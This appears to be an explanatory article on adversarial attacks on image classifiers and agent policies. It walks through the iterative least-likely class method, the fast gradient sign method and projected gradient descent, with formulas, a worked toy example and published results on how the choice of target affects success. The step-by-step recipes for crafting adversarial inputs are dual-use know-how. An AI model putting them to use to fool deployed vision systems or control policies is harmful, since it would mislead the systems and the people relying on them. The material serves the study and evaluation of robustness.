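# The iterative least-likely class attack and its adaptation from image classifiers to control policies

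## Classifiers, policies and small harmful changes to their inputs

The iterative least-likely class method is an attack on image classifiers. It alters a picture in many small steps to try to make the classifier assign it to the class initially rated least probable. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, and other researchers have since adapted it to agents, which are programs that choose one action after another in a game, a simulator or a robot. Both versions use the gradient of a model's loss with respect to its input, which is easiest to understand in a classifier.

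### How a classifier scores an image

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Kurakin and colleagues treat each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, with a separate number for every colour channel at every position. A classifier takes in these numbers, and its last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i|X) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

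Here X is the image, zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add to one. Suppose a toy classifier gives an image the logits 2 for "dog", 1 for "wolf" and 0 for "aeroplane". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's answer is "dog", but the probabilities also rank the other classes, with "aeroplane" the least likely.

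Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the probabilities fit a given class y:

J(X, y) = −log p(y|X)

In the toy example, the loss is 0.41 for "dog" and 2.41 for "aeroplane". The loss is zero when the model gives the class a probability of one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. In training, y is the correct label, but y can be any class in the formula. An attacker can therefore raise J for the true class to reduce its probability, or lower J for another class to increase that class's probability.

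Training adjusts the model's weights to make the loss small on given images, while an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*). The attacker therefore needs the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(X, y), which contains the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. If the entry for some pixel is 0.02, raising that pixel by one unit raises the loss by roughly 0.02. Backpropagation, which supplies the weight gradients in training, computes all these entries in one backward pass through the network, so the calculation takes little compute.

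### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Kurakin and colleagues start from an image that the classifier labels correctly and look for a second image that looks the same to a person but receives a different label. Classifiers misread adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. Kurakin and colleagues call every image their methods produce an "adversarial image", whether or not it fools the classifier, so the success rate has to be measured.

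It is hard to compute whether two images look the same to a person, so researchers instead limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget, ε. This is the largest change an attack may make to any single input value (a limit on the maximum norm, or ℓ∞ norm). The limit applies to each value separately, so an attack may change every pixel by the full ε at once. ε is only a rough measure of visibility. Mądry and colleagues point out that small rotations and shifts of an image look natural to a person but can still change many pixels by far more than ε.

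Papers state their budgets on different scales, so the budgets need converting before they can be compared. Kurakin and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 255 and keep ε at 16 or below in most of their experiments, where they judge that a viewer sees slight noise, if anything. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) rescales its images to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 16 on the first scale is about 0.063 on the second. The budget of 0.001 that Huang and colleagues use in some experiments is about a quarter of one brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale, a change that disappears when the image is converted back to ordinary 8-bit form.

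NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack targeted if the attacker chooses the class they want the model to output, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. An untargeted attack raises the loss J(X, y) for the true class, while a targeted attack lowers it for the chosen class. The least-likely class method is targeted but, unusually, the model's own probabilities determine the target.

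Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST defends it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Definitions of "black-box" vary. NIST reserves the term for attackers who know little or nothing about the system and can at most query it, and calls attacks with partial knowledge "gray-box". Huang and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training algorithm but not its trained weights, which NIST would class as gray-box. For gradient-based attacks, the most important distinction is whether the attacker has the parameters, because without them the attacker must get a gradient from another source.

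### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack of this family came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their argument starts with a linear model, one that multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a change ηᵢ to each input, the output shifts by the sum of all the products wᵢηᵢ. Each product involves one input only, and each input has its own allowance of ε, so there is nothing to trade off between them. The attacker does best by spending the whole allowance everywhere, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

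ηᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ)

This is why the method uses only the sign of the gradient. An input with a tiny weight moves as far as one with a large weight, because moving it less would not let any other input move further. If the limit applied instead to the total Euclidean length of the change, moving one input further would leave less room for the others, and Huang and colleagues show that the best direction would then be the gradient itself, scaled to the allowed length.

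With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the output shifts by εmn. This shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the aligned change moves the output by 10. Random changes of the same size, half up and half down, would mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.1. On this account, small changes do so much damage in images because images have so many pixels.

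A neural network is not linear, but its loss has a gradient, and close to a given image the gradient acts as a set of weights. Putting it in the place of w gives the fast gradient sign method:

X′ = X + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(X, y))

where y is the true class and X′ the altered image. The attack takes one step and requires one gradient.

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the formula is exact, meaning that no other change within the budget does more harm. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of those attacked with ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large budget, although people can still read the digits. For deep networks the formula is only an approximation, but it worked well on the networks of the time. The same budget gave an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network, a type of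 deep network. In the group's best-known demonstration, the output of the classifier GoogLeNet went from "panda" to "gibbon" after a change about as large as the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

The method can fail on a particular image because a higher loss makes a mistake more likely but does not ensure one (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). Researchers also disagree about what the method's success proves. Goodfellow and colleagues took it as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that premise and reported the opposite of what it predicts. A clean image and its attacked version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. This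 result counts against the explanation more than against the method, which only needs the gradient to point roughly toward higher loss. NIST mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception.

The recipe's weakness is that it assumes the gradient at X describes the loss all the way to the edge of the budget. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues discourage using it for either attack or defence. An iterative attack takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

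### Agents, policies and Q-values

A classifier gives one answer per image. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains programs, called agents, by reward. An agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situations it faces next. At every step the environment is in some state, a full description of the situation. The agent receives an observation, which may be partial or noisy, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a single number.

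The Atari game Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, is a common test case. The state is the complete internal condition of the game. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the observation is the last four screens in greyscale, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 input values. The actions are joystick moves, and the agent receives a reward when either side wins a point. OpenAI's introductory tutorial *Key Concepts in RL* warns that papers often write s, for state, where the agent has only an observation. Papers on attacks do the same, so a "state perturbation" is normally a change to the observation.

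The return is the reward an agent collects over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Huang and colleagues report total reward without the discount, averaged over ten episodes. Return is the natural measure of harm to an agent because a wrong action matters to the extent that it reduces reward, either at once or through the situations it leads to.

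A policy is the function an agent uses to turn an observation into an action or a distribution over actions. When the agent has a fixed list of actions, a policy network can have the same form as an image classifier. It takes in pixels, produces one logit for each action, and passes the logits through softmax to give the action distribution π(a|s), from which the agent draws its next action. OpenAI describes such a policy as being like a classifier over actions, and this similarity makes attacks on classifiers usable against agents. The similarity is weaker for a robot arm that chooses its joint movements from a continuous range, because it has no finite list of actions. Its policy commonly outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve instead.

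Some agents use a deep Q-network, or DQN, which estimates Q-values rather than outputting probabilities. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy (for a DQN, the best possible one). The agent always picks the action with the highest Q-value, so its policy is deterministic.

A policy network and a Q-network can take the same pixels as input, and both output one number per action, but the numbers mean different things. The policy network outputs probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The Q-network outputs estimates of future reward, which can be negative and have no meaningful sum. A probability of 0.01 means that the agent would seldom take the action, but it doesn't directly measure how much reward the agent would lose by taking it. A DQN has no least likely action until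 someone converts its Q-values into probabilities.

### What an observation attack may change

An observation attack changes what the agent perceives but not the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave the standard formal version in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the agent ν(s) instead, which must come from a set of permitted neighbours of s. The agent then chooses action a with probability π(a|ν(s)), and the environment moves on from s. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the permitted neighbours by a budget ε on each input value, as for images, and states that the attacker cannot change the underlying state, the rewards, or the action the agent has chosen.

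The attacker can still affect future states, but only by causing the agent to choose wrong actions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. An error in the reading does not move the car, but it can lead the car to plan a route into a wall. They also construct a toy environment with three states in which an attacker who misreports the state reduces the best ordinary policy's total reward to zero. A policy that acts at random collects some reward there because it ignores its observations. This example is extreme because the attacker can pass one state off as another, which a small ε on a camera image may not allow.

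Other research on robust agents uses similar terms for different threats, and an agent that withstands one may not withstand another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes observation attacks from three other threats: a hostile player acting inside the environment, someone tampering with the agent's actions after it has chosen them, and changes in the rules of the environment, as when a robot's limbs become heavier.

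### Two senses of "transfer"

Transferability is the tendency of an input that causes errors in one model to cause errors in another. Black-box attackers, who can't compute the target model's gradient, can use this by training a substitute model, computing the attack on it, and giving the resulting input to the target. Transfer can be partial, and it can work better in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with an ordinary network and tested them on a second network whose training had included adversarial images. The second network misclassified 19.6% of them, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the digits made with the second.

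Adaptation means reworking an attack method for a new kind of model, such as a policy instead of a classifier. People might also call this "transfer", but transferability concerns whether a finished input that fools one model also fools another. Huang and colleagues adapted the fast gradient sign method to Atari policies, then tested whether perturbations computed on one policy would transfer to another that had learned the same game.

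## How the attack works, step by step

The iterative least-likely class method replaces the single jump of the fast gradient sign method with many short steps towards one particular wrong class.

### The algorithm

The attacker first runs the clean image X through the classifier and picks the class with the lowest probability as the target:

y_LL = argmin_y p(y|X)

The target then stays fixed, even though the probabilities shift as the image changes. To lower the loss for that class, J(X, y_LL) = −log p(y_LL|X), Kurakin and colleagues step against its gradient:

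X′₀ = X

X′ₙ₊₁ = Clip_{X,ε} { X′ₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(X′ₙ, y_LL)) }

Here X′ₙ is the image after n steps and α is the step size. At each step the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, keeps only its signs, and lowers each pixel value by α where the gradient is positive or raises it by α where the gradient is negative.

Because the attack keeps only the signs of the gradient, it takes full-sized steps from the start, even though the target class is so unlikely. If the target class starts with a probability p of one in a million, the gradient of p is tiny. But the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so both gradients have the same signs and produce the same step.

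After each step, the clipping function brings back any pixel value that has strayed too far:

Clip_{X,ε}{X′}(x, y, z) = min{ 255, X(x, y, z) + ε, max{ 0, X(x, y, z) − ε, X′(x, y, z) } }

Here x and y are the pixel's coordinates and z is its colour channel. The inner maximum raises a value that has fallen too low, and the outer minimum lowers one that has risen too high. With ε = 16, a pixel value of 100 in the clean image can end up between 84 and 116, and a value of 250 can end up between 234 and 255. The limits are always calculated from the clean image, so the small steps can't add up to a change larger than ε.

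Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, which changes each pixel value by one brightness level per step, and run the attack for min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. That gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. Above 16, ε + 4 is smaller than 1.25ε, so ε = 32 gives 36 steps. They chose this rule heuristically, to give the image enough steps to reach the edge of its ε-neighbourhood while limiting the computation needed for the experiments. A pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the edge in ε steps, and the few extra steps leave some room for pixels that reverse direction.

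Pixels sometimes change direction between steps, because the gradient changes as the image changes. A pixel that goes up 12 times and down 8 times ends only 4 levels from where it began. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' observation that iterative methods make finer changes than the fast gradient sign method and do not always end on the edge of the neighbourhood.

A step size of one also keeps every pixel value a whole number, as long as ε is whole, so the result is a valid 8-bit image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) let pixel values vary continuously in their attacks and then had to round them, which made the adversarial images slightly worse.

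The algorithm has no stopping test. It runs for its full number of steps and returns the last image, even if the classifier switches to the target early or never switches.

### The basic iterative method and the one-step version

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method in the same paper. It uses the same clipping, step size and number of steps, but it moves away from the true class:

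X′ₙ₊₁ = Clip_{X,ε} { X′ₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(X′ₙ, y_true)) }

The plus sign makes the attack untargeted. The attacker has to know the true label, which the least-likely class method does not require.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, added a one-step version of the least-likely class method, which they call "step l.l.":

X′ = X − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(X, y_LL))

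This is the fast gradient sign method with the opposite sign and a different label. A variant in the same paper picks the target at random. The one-step formula needs no ε-clipping because a single step of size ε cannot exceed the budget, but that step can push a dark pixel below 0 or a bright one above 255. The paper's definition of clipping for the iterative methods also omits the 0 to 255 limits, so the fuller formula above is safer to implement.

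| Method | Class in the loss | What happens to that loss | Starting point | Gradients at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | true | rises | clean image | 1 |
| Basic iterative | true | rises | clean image | 20 |
| One-step least-likely class | least likely | falls | clean image | 1 |
| Iterative least-likely class | least likely | falls | clean image | 20 |
| Projected gradient descent, untargeted | true | rises | usually a random point within ε | attacker's choice |

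### Projected gradient descent

Most later papers call attacks of this kind projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name became standard through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which observed that the repeated sign step is "essentially projected gradient descent" on the negative of the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD arguably the most widely used gradient-based attack.

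Projection replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. When the budget limits the change to each pixel value, the permitted set is a box, and clipping each coordinate to the box's limits gives the nearest point, so clipping is a projection. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that Kurakin and colleagues' clipping function is the projection onto the intersection of the ε-box and the valid pixel range. Some descriptions of PGD present clipping and projection as different operations. For example, *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes PGD as projecting the image back "instead of clipping".

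Using the sign of the gradient differs from the textbook method, which steps along the gradient itself. Taking the sign divides each entry of the gradient by its own absolute value, which gives every pixel its own step size. Tao and colleagues point out that this removes the usual guarantee that the steps will settle at the best point, even for simple convex problems. Suppose the best value for some pixel is 10.5 and α is 1. A pixel that starts at 10 moves to 11, then back to 10, and keeps alternating until the steps run out.

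Later attacks set the step size differently. A common convention is α = ε/T for a run of T steps, which ensures the image stays inside the ε-box, but an attacker who wants a different number of steps has to start again. Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the attack. According to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), Croce and Hein attributed the limits of earlier evaluations mainly to fixed step sizes and a lack of variety in the attacks, and they responded with AutoAttack, a set of different attacks.

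PGD also usually starts from a random point in the ε-box, while Kurakin and colleagues start from the clean image. Random starts let an attacker make several attempts on the same image and keep the most harmful one, whereas an attack from the clean image gives the same result every time. Mądry and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier they had trained to resist attack, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network classified 93.2% of digits correctly after 40 steps from one random start, 90.4% when the attack had 20 starts, and 91.8% when it ran for 100 steps from one start. Longer runs may help partly because a pixel that starts at one edge of the box is 0.6 from the other edge, which is too far to cross in 40 steps of 0.01.

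These gains are modest, and another of their experiments suggests why. They attacked individual images from 100,000 random starts each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme values, although the end points lay far apart. Restarts therefore seem to help mainly on images where a slightly higher loss is enough to change the answer. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness. The evaluation in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps and three random restarts and keeps the worst result for each image.

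None of this depends on the choice of target. PGD aimed at y_LL differs from the iterative least-likely class method only in its random start, step size and step count. Some attacks without access to gradients also target the least likely class on the clean image, such as the black-box attack in *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025).

### A worked example with two pixels

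A toy classifier with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, is small enough to attack by hand. It knows three classes and computes their logits as follows:

dog = 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂

wolf = 0.4x₁ − 0.1x₂ − 0.4

plane = −0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 1

The clean image is (10, 10), and its true class is dog. The logits are 3 for dog, 2.6 for wolf and 0 for plane, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03. The classifier correctly predicts dog, and the least likely class is plane.

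To find the gradient of the loss for a class, take the average of all the classes' weights, each counted according to its probability, and subtract the weights of the class in question. At (10, 10) the average weights are 0.266 for x₁ and 0.022 for x₂. The two gradients the attacks need are therefore:

∇J(X, dog) = (0.266 − 0.2, 0.022 − 0.1) = (0.066, −0.078)

∇J(X, plane) = (0.266 + 0.2, 0.022 − 0.1) = (0.466, −0.078)

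The basic iterative method adds the signs of the dog gradient, which are (+1, −1). The first step takes the image to (11, 9), where dog and wolf tie at 3.1. The signs stay the same, and the second step takes it to (12, 8), where wolf scores 3.6 and dog 3.2, so the attack succeeds after two steps.

The least-likely class method subtracts the signs of the plane gradient, so each step moves the image by (−1, +1). Those signs never change in this example. If ε is 8 or more, the attack runs like this:

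| Step | Image | Dog | Wolf | Plane | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 10) | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | dog |
| 1 | (9, 11) | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | dog |
| 2 | (8, 12) | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | dog |
| 3 | (7, 13) | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | dog |
| 4 | (6, 14) | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | dog |
| 5 | (5, 15) | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | dog |
| 6 | (4, 16) | 2.4 | −0.4 | 1.8 | dog |
| 7 | (3, 17) | 2.3 | −0.9 | 2.1 | dog |
| 8 | (2, 18) | 2.2 | −1.4 | 2.4 | plane |

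Each step closes the gap between dog and plane by 0.4. The gap starts at 3, so plane overtakes dog only at step 8.

With ε = 4, the attack gets five steps. The first four bring the image to (6, 14). The fifth would move it to (5, 15), but clipping returns it to (6, 14), and the classifier still outputs "dog". Neither more steps nor a better algorithm would help. The plane logit minus the dog logit is 1 − 0.4x₁, so the plane logit is higher only when x₁ is below 2.5, and a budget of 4 lets x₁ fall only to 6. The basic iterative method would have fooled the classifier with a budget of 2.

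The failed attack also raises the probability of the correct class, dog. At (6, 14) the probability of plane has risen from 0.03 to 0.18, but the probability of dog has risen from 0.58 to 0.72 because the steps towards plane have suppressed wolf, the only other likely class at the start. A targeted attack that misses its target can still produce another wrong class along the way, but this one moves away from wolf, the easiest error to cause.

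The table also shows why the attacker chooses the target only once. By step 4, wolf has become the least likely class. An attacker who updated the target at every step would now target wolf and move the image back to (7, 13), where plane is again the least likely. The image would then alternate between these two points without ever changing the answer. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes a black-box attack that starts without a target and later fixes on whichever wrong class is most likely at that point. On this image, it would tend to settle on wolf.

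The one-step version would do exactly as well here, because the logits are linear and the gradient's signs never change. One step of size 4 gives (6, 14), and one of size 8 gives (2, 18). Repeated steps help only when the gradient changes along the way, as it does in a neural network.

### What a distant target costs on real images

The toy classifier makes the distant target look harder to reach than it usually is, because the attacker has only one useful pixel. Changing x₂ does not affect the gap between dog and plane, since both classes give it the same weight. Inception v3, the image classifier that Kurakin and colleagues attacked, takes 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, which gives the attacker 268,203 values to change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that in a linear model, many tiny shifts add up. On that reasoning, an attacker with ε = 4 can close a gap of 3 between two logits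 if the two classes' weights differ by only about three millionths per pixel value on average. This is only a rough guide, because the network is not linear.

Less likely target classes still tend to require larger changes to the image. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) ran a targeted form of the iterative sign attack on a small network for CIFAR, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged 0.013 on a 0 to 1 scale when the target was the runner-up class, 0.023 for a random class and 0.033 for the least likely class. These are about 3, 6 and 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

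On Inception v3, the same experiment showed almost no difference, with averages of 0.011, 0.012 and 0.011. But the smallest budget tested was 0.01, so nearly every attack may have succeeded at the lowest setting, whatever its target. Carlini and Wagner did find a difference on the same network when they searched for the smallest budget that worked. Their version of the iterative attack needed an average change of 0.004 when any wrong class would do, 0.01 for a random target and 0.03 for the hardest targets. A single large step aimed at the hardest targets never worked. They label the hardest case "Least Likely", but in their method section they describe it as the worst of 100 randomly sampled classes, so the figure may not apply exactly to y_LL.

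Part of this difficulty comes from the attack algorithm. Carlini and Wagner's slower attack reached the hardest targets with an average change of 0.01, a third of what the iterative sign steps needed. They also counted an attack as successful however large the change it required. Kurakin and colleagues fix ε in advance, so their attack fails on any target that needs a larger change, such as plane in the toy example with ε = 4.

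## Why the target is the least likely class

Kurakin and colleagues chose a distant target because an attack can otherwise succeed by causing a mistake that hardly matters. Reaching a distant target usually takes a larger change to the input.

### The argument from similar classes

The fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method don't specify which wrong class the classifier should predict. It is often one that already ranked close behind the true class, as wolf did in the toy example. Kurakin and colleagues accept this for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10, because each has only ten classes, which they consider highly distinct. ImageNet, the large photo collection they use, has 1,000 classes, some of them very similar. An untargeted attack there may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which they call an uninteresting error.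 They argue that a well-trained classifier usually ranks a class very unlike the true one last. An attack that makes the classifier predict this class therefore produces errors such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

They give examples rather than measurements, but later work supports their claim about untargeted attacks. Ozbulak (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, used the dataset's class hierarchy to examine how adversarial images are misclassified. Many untargeted errors fell in classes similar in meaning to the true one. Among adversarial images that transferred from one model to another, 71% were assigned to one of the five classes ranked highest for the clean image. If the errors had been spread evenly across all the wrong classes, the figure would have been below 1%.

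The finding also suggests a different remedy. Ozbulak argues that evaluations should account for the class hierarchy when counting untargeted successes. An evaluator could keep the untargeted attack but not count a swap between two sled dog breeds, which would exclude trivial errors without making the attack harder.

With fewer classes, the choice of target matters less. If there are only two and the classifier gets the clean image right, the least likely class is the only wrong one, and

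p(y_LL|X) = 1 − p(y_true|X)

With two classes, any change that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. The gradients have opposite signs, so the basic iterative method and the iterative least-likely class method take identical steps. With ten classes the two attacks can differ, though "highly distinct" fits CIFAR-10 only loosely, because its classes include cats and dogs as well as aeroplanes. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) uses almost the same example as Kurakin and colleagues to show that some targets are harder than others, since it is easier to make a model mistake a cat for a dog than for an aeroplane.

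### Practical advantages of the rule

The rule also lets an attacker use unlabelled images, because the model's own output supplies the target. In adversarial training, avoiding the true label prevents label leaking, in which a model learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation. An untargeted attack can also avoid the true label by using the model's most likely class instead, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend in their second paper.

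Using the least likely class also removes the need to choose targets by hand, which matters for an experiment on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A given model and image always produce the same target, so the targets don't change between runs. Random targets do change, and *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* reports that they make measured transfer rates fluctuate because some targets are much easier than others.

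However, two classifiers can rank different classes last for the same photograph, so a comparison of their resistance to the attack may partly reflect the difference in targets. A dataset that assigns targets in advance avoids this problem. For example, a set of 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks includes an official target class for each image.

### How much the bottom of the ranking means

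The rule treats a very low probability as a sign of dissimilarity, and the least likely class has an extremely low probability. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports average probabilities for 100 images on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier: about 0.8 for the most likely class, 0.08 for the second most likely, and 0.0000000174 for the least likely.

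A classifier is calibrated if the classes it assigns probability p are correct in a fraction p of cases. If the probability for the least likely class were calibrated, that class would be correct about once in 57 million images. The expected number of such images in ImageNet's whole validation set is about 0.0009, so the set is far too small to confirm that probability.

Training also does little to make these small probabilities accurate. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability. Once the probability has fallen to one in a million, training on that image barely changes the logit, and a further drop to one in a hundred million would barely reduce the loss. The standard training recipe for Inception v3 also includes label smoothing, which encourages the network not to rank the wrong classes by giving them all the same small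 target probability.

Poor calibration affects the rule less than one might expect, because the rule uses only the order of the classes. Dividing every logit by two would change the probabilities but leave the same class in last place. That class also doesn't have to be the most dissimilar one. For a photograph of a sled dog, the argument holds whether "aeroplane" or "teapot" comes last, but fails if another dog does. Ozbulak's results suggest that similar classes tend to rank near the top, which makes such a failure unlikely. This evidence is indirect, though, because his figures describe which classes adversarial images end up in, not which classes come last.

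### Why the least likely class need not be the hardest

Even a reliable ranking would not identify the hardest target. For a linear classifier, the budget at which class j draws level with the true class is

εⱼ = (z_true − zⱼ) / Σᵢ |wⱼᵢ − w_trueᵢ|

where wⱼᵢ is the weight that class j gives to pixel i. The least likely class has the lowest logit and therefore the largest gap on top of the fraction. But the sum underneath can also be large, and it measures how quickly the attacker can close the gap.

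In the toy classifier, plane draws level with dog at a budget of 3 / 0.4 = 7.5. Suppose the classifier also knows a fourth class:

ship = −0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 4

At the clean image (10, 10), ship is the least likely class, with a logit of −1. This is 4 below dog's logit, but each unit of budget narrows the gap by 1, so the two are equal at a budget of 4. At (5, 15), the logits are 3.5 for ship, 2.5 for dog, 1.5 for plane and 0.1 for wolf, so the classifier outputs "ship". Ship is easier to reach than plane, the class ranked just above it at the clean image.

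In neural networks too, the model's confidence in a class is not the best guide to whether an attack targeting that class will succeed, at least among the easier targets. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares ranking target classes by confidence with ranking them by a score that also requires gradients. Successful attacks clustered more strongly at the top of the ranking by score.

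### Trying every target

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* avoids having to guess which target is hardest. For each image, Carlini and Wagner define three cases:

- In the best case, they attack every wrong class and report the one that was easiest to reach.
- In the average case, they pick one wrong class at random.
- In the worst case, they attack every wrong class and report the one that was hardest to reach.

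"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. On an image that the model already gets wrong, the best case requires no change.

The protocol takes nine attacks per image on a dataset with ten classes and would take 999 on ImageNet, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes there. The hardest of 100 random targets is on average about the tenth hardest of all 999, so their worst case for ImageNet is probably somewhat easier than the true worst case. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the change that their own attack needed, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

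| Dataset | Classes | Best case | Average case | Worst case | Worst divided by best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |

The images differ in size, so only the ratios are comparable between rows. The choice of target matters most on ImageNet, which fits Kurakin and colleagues' view that the large dataset needs different treatment. But even with ten digits, the hardest target requires almost twice as much change as the easiest. The gap is wider when the attacker tries to alter as few pixels as possible. On ImageNet, that attack changed an average of 48 pixels in the best case and 5,200 in the worst.

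The choice of target can also determine whether an attack appears to work. A single gradient-sign step, with the budget raised as far as necessary, reached the easiest target for 100% of MNIST images and 99% of CIFAR-10 images. The rates were 42% and 51% for a random target, and 0% and 1% for the hardest target.

The three cases serve different purposes. Testing whether a classifier is safe requires finding the easiest error, because an attacker who only wants a mistake will look for that one. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate way of finding this error. An attack that reaches the least likely class shows that the classifier is vulnerable, but a failed attack on that class is little evidence that the classifier is safe, as the toy example showed.

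### Experiments on the target's rank

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) ranked the classes by the model's prediction for the original image and moved the target from second place down to last. They studied transfer, so an attack computed on one model succeeded only if a different model output the target class. They used the 1,000 images from the 2017 competition and a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacks normally ran for 300 gradient-sign steps, with additions such as momentum and random resizing to help the result transfer.

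The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with cross-entropy and two other losses. The logit loss raises the target's logit. Po+Trip, from earlier work, strengthens the gradient as the attack proceeds and pushes the image away from its original class.

| Rank of the target | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| 10th | 76.7 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
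| 200th | 49.7 | 58.4 | 75.0 |
| 500th | 43.1 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| 800th | 37.0 | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| 1,000th (last) | 25.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |

The attack's success rate falls at every step down the ranking, whichever loss it uses. The logit attack loses 4.0 points between 200th and 500th place and 12.3 points between 800th and last. If the order of the unlikely classes were noise, the rates should level off somewhere below 200th place. The bottom of the ranking therefore does contain information about how hard a class is to reach, despite the doubts about calibration. These rates are averages over many images, so they don't show that the last class is the hardest for any particular image. They also measure difficulty rather than dissimilarity.

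The results also show why an evaluation should include difficult targets. Cross-entropy, the loss that Kurakin and colleagues use, is the most successful of the three losses when the target is the runner-up class and the least successful when it is the least likely class, where its success rate is less than half that of the logit loss. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit, which is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the target's probability. The gradient therefore shrinks once the attack starts to succeed on the model it has access to, while the gradient of the logit loss stays constant. This is probably not the full explanation, because steps that use only the gradient's sign stay the same size however small the gradient becomes.

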